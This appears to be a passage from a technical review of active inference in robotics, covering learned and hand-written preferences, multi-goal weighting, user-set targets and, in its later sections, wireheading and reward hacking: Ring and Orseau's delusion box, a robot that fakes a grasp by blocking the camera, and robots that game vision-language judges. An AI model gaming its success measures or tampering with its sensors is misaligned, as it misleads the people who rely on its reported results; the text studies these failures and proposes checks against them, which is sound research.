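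The team tested the agent on 32 simulated tasks, with a million training steps for each. It matched or beat every competitor on every task. The published success rates average 88% for the new agent, 52% for DreamerV3 with an added incentive to copy the expert, and 44% for the best system that copied both the expert and its own successes. Since this version of DreamerV3 also used demonstrations, they alone don't explain the new agent's advantage over it. But the systems differ in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference regret.

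The agent did badly on a few tasks, with success rates of 8% at inserting a peg and 30% at soccer. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some objects cover too few pixels for the agent to follow them, which may also be why the Keio system never switched the light bulb on or off.

They then let two real arms learn by practice, with 125 episodes for each system and success rates measured over the last 20:

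| Task | Preference regret | DreamerV3 with copying | Best other competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a 7Bot arm to a target pose | 34% | 17% | 29% |
| Pick up a block with a PX100 arm | 89% | 81% | 79% |

Each rate comes from 80 episodes across four runs per system, so the eight-point lead in picking up the block amounts to about six episodes. The five-point lead over the best competitor on the other arm is also well within the variation between runs.

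The team deliberately included flaws in the demonstrations, such as shaking the arm before picking up the block. A person watching would know that the shaking was not part of the task, but the agent can discover this only because the reward for picking up the block is the same without it. Careless demonstrations are therefore acceptable only if success is defined carefully. If the reward had also counted merely touching the block, the agent would have had no reason to lift it.

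### Preferences that nobody chose

The third approach uses no expert, success label or reward. Torresan and colleagues left learned preferences for future work, and suggested keeping a running count for each possible outcome. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues had already tried this in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021), with a method they call Pepper.

The agent first explores and learns a world model, which the researchers then freeze. It starts the next stage with no preference for any state over another, and repeats two steps:

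1. Act for one episode, choosing plans with low expected free energy.
2. Add to the count of each state according to how often it occurred, then divide by the total to get the new preferences.

Suppose there are three places, A, B and C, each with a starting count of 1. In its first episode, the agent spends six steps in A, three in B and one in C. The counts become 7, 4 and 2, which gives preferences of 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. The agent may have spent more time in A only because it started there, but it now prefers to return there. After ten more episodes spent entirely in A, the preference for A would be 0.95.

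Information gain counteracts this habit as long as the agent has something left to learn. In a world that never changes, the agent has less and less to learn, so the habit comes to dominate its behavior.

The researchers tested this in FrozenLake, a grid of ice, holes and goal tiles. They removed the usual rewards, which are 10 points for reaching the goal and a loss of 0.25 for moving into a hole. When the map stayed the same, the agents settled in a small patch of the grid. When it changed every 20 steps, they kept exploring, and their paths varied most between episodes. When it changed at every step, they went to one of two favourite locations, usually the nearer one, regardless of the map.

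Other agents formed preferences over types of tile instead of internal states. Most tiles were neutral, so these agents' preferences shifted toward neutral tiles, although some came to prefer a type of tile that marked a subgoal.

The second environment was a three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. An agent that started next to a wall stayed where it was.

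This looks a lot like the dark-room problem. The usual reply relies on what an animal already expects, such as food and water. But Pepper's agents started without such expectations and learned theirs from whatever they saw most often. A wall was easy to see repeatedly and to predict.

People wouldn't want a household robot that stares at walls, but the agents' preferences weren't misspecified in the usual sense, because nobody had specified a goal. Sajid and colleagues note that preferences formed this way can conflict with objective goals, as in kleptomania. They present the lack of a reward as both an advantage and a limitation: "we forego control over the agent's behaviour."

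The designers still influenced the result through choices that didn't appear to be about goals. They decided where the agents started, how often the map changed, how many categories of state the model could distinguish, how much of the room was grey, and how long the agents would remember. When they erased the old counts every five episodes, the agents formed weaker preferences and explored more consistently.

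A designer could try to use this influence, for example by letting a robot spend its first weeks in a tidy house so that it comes to prefer tidiness. But the counts would also include the colour of the walls and the corner where the robot spent the most time, and the designer would have no direct way to remove them. The researchers advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as with autonomous vehicles. In those cases, they write, someone would have to establish precise preferences under supervision.

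## Machines with competing goals, and who sets the weights

People who write a robot's preferences by hand usually want more than one thing. A household robot should finish its work quickly without waking anyone, but the faster it moves, the more noise it makes. Active inference handles this by giving each type of sensor reading, or channel, its own preference distribution. *pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022), which introduces an open-source library for building active inference agents, calls these channels modalities, by analogy with vision and hearing.

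### How separate preferences add up

For each channel, the designer assigns relative log-probabilities to the possible readings, as in the charger example. To judge a plan, the robot adds up the log-probabilities of the readings it expects in all the channels.

Suppose the designer gives "on time" a score of 2 and "late" a score of 0. In a second channel, "quiet" scores 3 and "loud" scores 0. The robot can hurry, which makes it punctual and loud, or go slowly, which makes it late and quiet. If both plans are equally informative, the totals decide:

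| Plan | Original scores | Time scores doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Go slowly | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Doubling the scores in the time channel makes the robot hurry. Doubling the punctuality weight in a reward function that gave 2 points for punctuality and 3 for quiet would have the same effect, because the softmax only subtracts a constant from each channel's scores, and that constant is the same for both plans. The softmax does make the change harder to notice, since the preferred probability of being on time rises only from 0.88 to 0.98.

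The number of sensors matters too. If the designer adds a second microphone and gives it the same noise preference, the robot counts noise twice, even though nobody has changed their mind about noise. Going slowly now scores 6, so the robot slows down again.

Separate channels also can't express a preference that depends on a combination, such as cups in the cupboard and plates in the dishwasher. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets the designer define one preference over a group of readings, such as an object's shape and position together. The designer then has to score every combination, so three kinds of object and ten places need 30 scores instead of 13.

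A designer can give a robot no preference about a channel in two ways. One is to give every reading the same score. The channel's risk plus ambiguity then equals a constant minus its information gain, so the robot still has a reason to seek informative readings there. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* instead sets the preference equal to the agent's prediction. This makes the risk zero and leaves only the ambiguity, which counts against plans that lead to noisy readings.

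### A frame that trades stiffness for calm

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* includes one simulated structure with a single goal and one with competing goals. In the first, an agent slides a 1 kg load to one of ten positions along a metre-long aluminium beam to bend it as much as possible. The supports at the beam's ends change without warning. The scores for the six levels of deformation run from 0 to 5, which gives the highest level a preferred probability of 0.63. Over 100 runs, the agent ended up performing about 15% better than a version that learned but didn't seek information.

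The second structure is a frame with two columns and a beam across the top. A load shakes it ten times a second from the left, from the right or from above, and the agent has to work out which from three accelerometers. It can set the stiffness of the columns and of the beam to one of five levels, from 0.8 to 1.2 times normal. The designers wanted little vibration but also as little stiffness as possible, since they treated stiffness as a limited resource. They chose these formulas for the scores:

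vibration score = −(level − 1)^1.3

stiffness score = −(level − 1)^0.6, for the columns and the beam separately

| Level | Vibration | Columns | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −2.46 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| 4 | −4.17 | −1.93 | −1.93 |
| 5 | −6.06 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| 6 | −8.10 | | |

Because the exponent for vibration, 1.3, is greater than 1, each extra level of vibration adds a larger penalty than the last. For stiffness, with an exponent of 0.6, the first increase adds the largest penalty. The team explains the directions of these preferences but gives no reason for the exponents. It describes the channels as having an "implicit unit weight", meaning that it didn't multiply any of them by a further number.

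The exponents still act as weights. Suppose that raising both parts from the lowest stiffness to the highest would reduce the vibration to level 1. The extra stiffness adds a penalty of 4.59 points, so the change is worthwhile if the flexible frame would vibrate at level 5, but not if it would vibrate at level 4. If the exponent for vibration were 1, the penalty for level 5 would be only 4 points, and the agent would leave the frame flexible.

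After exploring, the agent found sensible settings. When the load pushed sideways, it stiffened the columns and kept the beam flexible, and when the load pushed down on the beam, it did the reverse. Over 50 runs, it achieved higher average efficiency than versions that lacked information seeking or learning, or that acted at random.

The team measured efficiency as 1 divided by the product of the vibration level and the total stiffness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This measure can rank frames differently from the agent's preferences. The preferences penalize a fully flexible frame at vibration level 2 by 1 point and a fully stiff frame at level 1 by 4.59, so the agent prefers the flexible one. Before rescaling, the efficiency formula gives the flexible frame 0.31 and the stiff one 0.42, which favors the stiff one. The designers therefore wrote down two conflicting versions of what they wanted.

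The vibration levels are also relative, because the designers used a separate scale for each pattern of vibration that the agent could recognise. They derived the levels from 1,000 trial interactions with random settings. One load is three times as heavy as the others, so a shake that counts as mild under that load could count as severe under a lighter one. The team acknowledges that this brings "a subjective element" into measuring performance.

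The paper argues that active inference differs from reinforcement learning because active inference doesn't reduce behaviour to maximising a single reward. The agent values information as well as its goals, but the goals are combined into one sum, so a gain in one channel can make up for a loss in another. The paper leaves a comparison with reinforcement learning to future work, so its results don't show whether a reward with the same trade-offs would have worked as well.

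### A target for the user to set

The designers of the frame fixed its trade-off in advance. In *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (2024), Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues let the user choose the trade-off. In their main example, a robot arm repeatedly loads a dishwasher and then dries the dishes. It can lift them straight onto a high rack, which is quick but risky for a fragile jar, or put them on a towel and move them to the floor, which is slower but safer.

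The designer writes the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "wash the dishes and later dry them". A planner finds sequences of actions that complete the task and keeps only the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those for which no other plan is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. Active inference then chooses among these plans, using the user's preference and the information each plan would provide about the costs. The robot doesn't know the costs beforehand, partly because its motion planner relies on random sampling, so it estimates them from experience each time it does the task.

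The user's preference is a bell curve over the total costs, with a target and a width for each. If the costs are independent, it has this form:

ln P\* = −½ Σ [(cost − target) / width]² + constant

Suppose the user's target is 80 seconds and a risk of 3, with a width of 2 for risk. The following table gives the sum of squares for two plans with made-up costs, and lower is better:

| Plan | Time | Risk | Time width of 20 s | Time width of 10 s |
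|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 60 s | 8 | 7.25 | 10.25 |
| Towel and floor | 120 s | 2 | 4.25 | 16.25 |

Halving the width for time makes time count four times as much, and the robot switches from the towel to the rack. The widths are therefore weights, but Amorese and colleagues also suggest widening the curve when a user is unsure of the target or wants the robot to learn about other trade-offs. A user who widens it only for time, to encourage exploration, also makes time matter less than risk.

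The first stage, the Pareto stage, stops the robot from choosing a plan that matches its target over one that is both faster and safer. Suppose the target is 80 seconds with a risk of 3. A plan that matches it exactly scores higher on the bell curve than one that takes 70 seconds with a risk of 2, but the Pareto stage has already discarded the slower, riskier plan. This protection depends on the robot's estimates of time and risk, which may be poor at first.

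A target can also select compromises that a weighted sum never would. Suppose a third plan takes 95 seconds with a risk of 6. It is Pareto-optimal, but for any weighting of time and risk, either the rack or the towel has a lower total. A bell curve centred on the third plan would select it. A reward could do the same if the designer based it on the squared distance from a target, so the advantage comes from using a target, not from active inference.

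Amorese and colleagues benchmarked their method against earlier ones, tested it in a simulated exploration of the surface of Mars, and ran the dishwashing task on a real robot arm. They report that it outperformed the other methods. It learned several of the best trade-offs while following the user's preference, and users could adjust the balance between these two aims.

Completing the task is never part of the trade-off. The designer can add safety rules to the logical description, and then no amount of time saved can make up for breaking one. The frame lacks this protection because its agent can trade any goal for another. But the logical description's guarantee assumes that each action always leads to the state the designer listed. The plan includes a dropped jar only as a risk, not as one of those states.

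### When the user changes the goal

Two members of the same team tested what happens when the user's interests change during a mission. In *Active Inference in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Autonomous Robotic Exploration*, Wakayama, Candela and colleagues (2024) simulated a flying robot that helps a geologist find minerals. They used real measurements of reflected light from a mining district in Nevada and a map on which geologists had labelled the minerals. At each step, the robot chose a site and received a report of the mineral found there.

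The geologist's preference is a list of 14 probabilities, one for each group of minerals. In the first test, pyrophyllite got 0.8 and the other 13 shared the remaining 0.2. Wakayama and colleagues contrast this with rewards, which they say are hard to interpret and need experts to adjust them by hand. A probability may well be easier for a geologist to read, but the geologist is still setting a weight, probably without thinking of it as one. A preference of 0.8 makes pyrophyllite 52 times as probable as any other group, which is equivalent to a reward 3.95 points higher. If the geologist had written 0.5, the difference would have been 2.56.

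When the preference stayed the same, active inference did about as well as a standard method that favours sites with high average rewards so far. When the wanted mineral changed every 20 steps, active inference did better than all four competing methods. Average past rewards are a poor guide once the goal changes, because they reflect how useful a site was for finding the previous mineral. The active inference robot learned which minerals each site was likely to contain, and could apply that knowledge to the new goal. When pyrophyllite became the target again at step 80, the robot could go to a good site, although it hadn't found one during the first 20 steps.

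Because the goal was separate from the model of the world, the geologist only had to edit a list. Thompson sampling, one of the competing methods, also learned a model of the minerals, but it was still exploring other sites at that point. The difference between the two methods is how they explored.

### An arm that asks what the user wants

A user who can't express a goal in numbers may still recognise a good movement. Paterson and colleagues simulated an arm that has to touch two of four objects at once. They used two programs, a controller that moves the arm and a broker that tries to find out which two objects the user has in mind.

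There are six possible pairs, and the broker starts by giving each a probability of one sixth. It then repeats these steps:

1. The controller generates 32 or 64 possible movements, depending on the arm.
2. The broker picks the one whose approval or rejection should tell it most about the pair, and shows it to the user as a preview.
3. The user reports being satisfied or dissatisfied.
4. The broker updates the six probabilities with Bayes' rule and calculates how likely each object is to be a target.
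5. The controller uses these four probabilities as weights, generates new movements and carries out the first command of the best one.

For example, suppose the preview brings the arm close to objects A and B. The user would approve with probability 0.9 if the targets are A and B, 0.5 if only one of them is a target, and 0.1 if the targets are C and D (these numbers are made up). If the user approves, the probability that the targets are A and B rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The approval also changes the weights, which the user doesn't see, to 0.63 each for A and B and 0.37 each for C and D.

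Some information is lost on the way to the controller. If the broker has narrowed the choice to two equally likely pairs, A and B or C and D, all four weights are 0.5, just as they were before the first question.

The user in the experiment was a program, and answering took it no time. A person would have found the task laborious, because the broker asks a question before every command, and each command moves the arm for only 0.03 or 0.05 seconds:

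| Links in the arm | Median answers before success | Average final probability of the true pair | Success with questions | Success when told the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.23 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 28 | 0.34 | 77% | 100% |
| 5 | 38 | 0.18 | 72% | 97% |
| 6 | 52 | 0.18 | 78% | 95% |

The medians cover only successful attempts. Asking whether each object is a target would identify the pair in at most three questions, if the user answered reliably. Previews make more sense when a user can't easily name the goal, but this task didn't require them.

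With five or six links, the broker ended up assigning the true pair an average probability of 0.18, barely above the one sixth it started with. The arm still succeeded in about three quarters of those attempts, perhaps often by trying to touch all four objects. Paterson and colleagues didn't test an arm that ignored the answers and weighted the objects equally, so we can't tell how much the questions helped.

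The simulated user also judged each preview against all the other movements the controller had generated, so its approval meant that a movement was better than most of them. A person who saw only one preview couldn't know that. Because the broker's model of the user's answers was exactly right, Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how the system would cope with real people.

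### Who does the work

| System | What the designer supplies | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive frame | A score for every level of vibration and stiffness | Nothing |
| Dishwashing arm | The task in temporal logic, the possible actions and the types of cost | A target and a width for each cost |
| Mineral survey | The sites and mineral groups | 14 probabilities, which can change at any time |
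| Arm that asks questions | The possible goals, a measure of closeness and a model of how people answer | Often dozens of yes-or-no answers |

The frame needs the least input from its user, but a building owner who minded vibration more than the designers did would have to get them to change an exponent. The dishwashing arm's owner can make that kind of correction, but must specify more numbers as the number of goals grows. A full bell curve, including how the costs vary together, takes five numbers for two costs and 20 for five.

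The questioning arm's user doesn't have to supply any numbers, but its designers had to decide in advance which goals the user could have. The broker can only choose among pairs of objects, so a user who wanted the arm to touch three objects, or to avoid one, couldn't tell it so. The designers also set no penalty for asking questions. With a penalty for taking up the user's time, the broker could have stopped asking once the answers no longer helped enough to justify it, but someone would first have had to decide how to weigh a minute of the user's time against a successful reach.

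## When the preferred observation arrives without the intended result

A robot can have the right goals and weights and still fail its owner, because it judges success by its own sensors. A power sensor accidentally stuck on "charging" would satisfy the charger robot's preference even if the battery were flat. The robot could also cause the false reading itself, if that were the easiest way to observe "charging".

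In the extreme version, called wireheading, an agent interferes with the equipment that measures its success. The name refers to rats in the 1950s that had electrodes in their brains and stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers have discussed wireheading extensively in theory but demonstrated it in few experiments.

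### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between the world and an agent's sensors and lets the agent rewrite whatever comes through. They called it a delusion box:

o = d(o_e)

Here o_e is the observation the world sends, d is a program the agent chooses, and o is what the agent receives. Ring and Orseau asked which of four ideal agents would use the box. They assumed each agent had unlimited computing power and had explored enough to be fairly sure the box existed.

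The reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it sets the box to report the highest reward, 1, from then on. This is worthwhile once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it could get without using the box. If r is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83.

The goal-seeking agent is closer to a robot with a preferred observation, because its goal depends only on what it observes. The value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If the honest route takes m steps and the box can produce the right observations in k steps, the agent uses the box once the box's probability of working exceeds 2^(k − m). For a charger ten steps away and a fake reading one step away, this threshold is about 0.2%.

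The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to produce an easily predicted sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it generated itself.

### Testing a preference distribution

A planning agent in active inference combines two of these agents. Its preference makes it seek a goal, and its information gain makes it seek knowledge. To see which of them wins, suppose the charger robot can also bridge two wires so that its power sensor always reads "charging". The preference is still 0.98 for "charging" and 0.02 for "not charging":

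| Plan | Pragmatic value | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the dock | −1.13 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Bridge the wires | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The robot chooses the plan with the lower expected free energy, so it bridges the wires. Information gain favours driving, but by much less than the preference favours the certain reading. The ambiguity term doesn't penalise bridging the wires, because it penalises noisy sensors and a sensor stuck on one value has no noise. Even a perfectly reliable dock and sensor would only produce a tie, because both plans would then lead to the same reading.

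The argument therefore applies to a preference over observations, but only if the robot's model includes the shortcut. A robot whose designer listed five driving moves can't plan to touch its own wiring. A robot that learns its own model might discover the shortcut by accident, and because its score includes information gain, it also has a reason to try actions with unknown effects.

Faking an observation can also harm the robot. A robot that fakes its power reading eventually runs out of power, and if its model predicts this and it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to charge properly. Ring and Orseau consider agents that can come to harm, and suggest that a goal-seeking agent might either pursue its real goal or first find somewhere safe to use the box. Many household goals lack this protection, because a robot that only appears to have put a ball in a pan suffers no harm.

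Replacing rewards with preferences neither creates nor removes this weakness. An active inference agent that takes the reward signal as its preferred observation is in the same position as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent. The important difference is where the signal comes from. An engineer who trains a robot in simulation can calculate the reward from the simulator's record of where everything is, which doesn't depend on the robot's cameras. A robot that plans from its preferences in a real kitchen can judge the result only from its sensors and its model.

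### The dark room

The prediction-seeking agent settles somewhere dark and quiet, as any agent that avoids surprise would, according to the dark room objection. The usual reply to the objection is that the agent's preferences rule this out.

The information gain term in expected free energy can also get an agent out of a dark room, but it doesn't give the agent anything useful to do afterward. Suppose an agent has no preference between two readings and so gives each a probability of 0.5. In the dark room it always gets the same reading, for a score of 0.69. In a lit room, where both readings are equally likely and either would reveal something the agent doesn't know, the score is 0, so the agent leaves the dark room for the lower score. Once it has learned all it can in the lit room, both rooms score 0.69 and it has no reason to choose one over the other.

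So even on the usual reply, the designer has to supply whatever makes a robot useful. The designer also has to write a prior that the dark room doesn't satisfy, and such a prior is easy to get wrong.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a preference of 0.98 for its camera reporting "no dust". Cleaning the floor produces that report 90% of the time, and parking in the dark under a sofa produces it every time. If the camera is accurate in the light, cleaning scores 0.09 and hiding scores 0.02. Lower scores are better, so the robot hides. The same problem affects any preference for the absence of something, such as dust, noise or error messages, if the sensor gives the same reading when it can't detect the thing as when the thing is absent.

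### Two early cases with cameras

A robot doesn't need access to its own wiring to produce a misleading reading. It may only have to stand in the right place.

In the best-known example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched two clips of a robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward that would explain these choices, and the robot learned to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that when the task was to grasp an object, the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

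The same work shows that making a goal easier to specify doesn't guarantee the intended result. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Writing a reward for it by hand took two hours and produced a clumsier flip. But the person making the comparisons saw the robot from only one camera, and in the grasping task that view wasn't enough to tell whether the robot had grasped the object.

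Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, gave a real robot arm 80 example images of success for each of three tasks. An image classifier learned to estimate the probability that an image showed success, and the robot's reward was the logarithm of that probability. A robot trained on this reward can reach situations unlike any the classifier was trained on, some of which the classifier misclassifies as successes.

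The team tried two remedies. One was to show a person the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and ask whether it was. The other was to keep retraining the classifier with the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. These are the success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Classifier alone | With questions | With the robot's attempts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
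| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The zeros may not all come from the robot exploiting the classifier, since a reward can also fail by giving too little guidance. But the remedies targeted false successes, and with them combined, the robot solved all three tasks with only 25 to 75 questions per task. Asking about the images the classifier was least sure about worked less well. A robot that seeks high scores ends up where the classifier is confident, so mistakes there do the most damage.

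In the cloth task, Singh and colleagues also tried a simple reward for moving the hand to a target position. The hand reached the target, but the cloth didn't cover the box. An attractor prior with the same target would have had the same problem.

### Visual judges in 2026

Engineers now often use a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model compares a video of the robot with a written instruction, so nobody has to collect example images for each task. But these models make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 although the video ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel. It also gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

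*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found that models tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. The models were nearly perfect when success meant an object had visibly moved. When success depended on whether two parts were touching, as in assembly, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. *VLAW* (2026) reduced the number of false successes by accepting a "yes" only when the model gave it a probability above 0.8.

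Training a robot on such judgements makes the errors more common. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) had robots learn 40 tasks from scratch with a visual judge as the only source of reward. The robots reached 50% success on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on five with Gemini 3 Pro. In many of the other tasks, the judge gave high scores for progress although the robot achieved little. Some of these robots had only brought an object close to its destination or aligned it correctly. With the team's own model as the judge, trained to reason about changes between video frames, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When the team left realistic failures out of that model's training data, robots found many more ways to earn high scores without succeeding.

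Even a rising success rate can hide the problem. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a visual judge called Robometer. They then ran the results on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each version:

| Source of the reward | Opened the middle drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
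| Visual judge | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the drawers | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Visual judge, with the other drawers put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with the judge made the robot better at the task but nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures, because the judge scored those failures almost as highly as successes. Among the robot's attempts before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Most failures achieved almost nothing, so opening any drawer scored well by comparison. For the version in the last row, the team redrew each final scene with every drawer except the correct one back in its original position before the judge scored it, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit.

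### How far the lesson carries over

None of these robots used active inference, but the mathematics is close. Luo and colleagues explain their result with this formula for how training changes the probability of an attempt:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

R is the judge's score, and β sets how strongly training keeps the robot close to its earlier behaviour. The exponential factor is the usual conversion from a reward to a preference, with 1/β in place of λ. If a designer converted Robometer's scores into a preference with λ = 10, an outcome with the average score for the middle drawer would be only 1.35 times as probable as one with the average score for the wrong drawer. The wrong drawer would be about 74 times as probable as an ordinary failure. An active inference robot with this preference would strongly favour opening a drawer, with only a slight preference for the middle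 one.

A bell-curve preference centred on a photograph is safer than a classifier in one respect, because only the photograph gets the highest score, whereas a classifier may give its highest score to a strange image that doesn't resemble any real success. But the robot can still match the photograph without achieving the intended result. A hand in front of an object and a hand around it can look the same to one camera, so both would get a high score.

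The amount of searching also matters. Luo and colleagues trained each robot for 5,040 episodes, which gave it many chances to find behaviour that the judge overrates. The Keio tabletop robot chose among 64 movements learned from people, none of whom had demonstrated a trick. Agents that practise against a learned preference, like those of Shin and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, are in much the same position as the robots that learned from visual judges.

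There seems to be no published case of an active inference robot finding such a shortcut for itself. This is only weakly reassuring, since most of these robots have had few actions to choose from and could not reach their own sensors. In the closest case, the iCub humanoid's arm responded to a marker on a tool as if it were the robot's hand, but the researchers, not the robot, had created the false signal. The Keio robot's empty gripper resulted from a different kind of error, because the robot's prediction matched the photograph but the resulting scene did not.

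### Preferences over inferred states

The most direct protection is to define the goal in terms of what the robot infers about the world instead of what it senses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed this for agents in general, to address the delusion box problem.

For the charger, the model would need one variable for whether current is flowing and another for whether the sensor is intact. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly includes any distortion of the agent's signal in the hidden state. With both variables, the robot predicts that bridging the wires will produce the reading "charging" but no current. If the preference of 0.98 now applies to the current, bridging the wires scores 4.02 and driving to the dock scores 0.59. The robot chooses the lower score, so it drives to the dock.

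This works only for shortcuts that the model represents correctly. Suppose the designer never considered a faulty or altered sensor. In the earlier example, a "charging" reading is 90 times as likely at the dock as away from it. After two such readings, a robot that started out 99% sure it was away from the dock will be about 99% sure it has reached its preferred state of being docked. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* warns that inaccurate models also cause much simpler failures, such as a person mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

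The goal can also make an inferred state wrong, as with the blocked robot arm whose target biased its estimate of its own position. When a robot learns its internal states from images, the designer may not know which of them means that current is flowing. The designer then has to pick the preferred state by showing the robot an image of success, so the goal is again limited to what the camera can show.

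### Information gain and soft preferences

Information gain protects against shortcuts that leave the robot with nothing to learn, such as a covered camera or a bridged sensor, but only if it outweighs the preference. Wei's formula gives it a weight of only 1/λ relative to reward.

In the charger example, the robot prefers driving to the dock over bridging the wires only if the designer's score for "charging" is below about 1.15. With a score of 1, the preference weakens to 0.73 for "charging" and 0.27 for "not charging". Driving then scores 0.27 and bridging the wires scores 0.31, where lower is better. With a precision of 1 in the choice between the two plans, the robot drives to the dock only 51% of the time, so weakening the preference enough to make tampering unattractive also makes the robot unreliable.

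The protection also weakens as the robot learns. A robot that is certain of reaching the dock and trusts its sensor expects to learn nothing from the trip, so information gain gives it no reason to choose the real charger over the fake reading.

A wider bell curve around a goal photograph accepts the right scene under different lighting, but it also accepts more wrong scenes. A narrower curve excludes more wrong scenes but may reject the right one when the lighting changes. Neither can separate two situations that look identical to the camera. Singh and colleagues' bookshelf task shows the advantage of accepting more than one image, since their classifier counted a book in any empty slot as a success, while a single goal photograph would have specified one slot.

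### Preferences that designers can read

With a short list of probabilities, a designer can catch some mistakes before the robot moves, such as a preference for the wrong mineral or a following distance that doesn't change with speed. But a designer who checked the charger's preference would see 0.98 for "charging" and approve it. The mistake is in the sensor model, which links the reading to the battery, and in the list of things the robot can do to its own sensors. Designers would have to check those parts too, and in a robot that learned its model, they may be millions of numbers in a neural network.

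When nobody can read the model, designers can still test the goal. Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs no further training:

1. Record the robot's attempts before it has learned from the judge.
2. Have a person or a simulator label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

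The check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The same test should work for a preference distribution, with the logarithm of the preferred probability as the score, although nobody appears to have tried it on an active inference robot. It would have exposed the problem with the cleaning robot's preference, for example, but only if someone had thought to include a few recordings from under the sofa.
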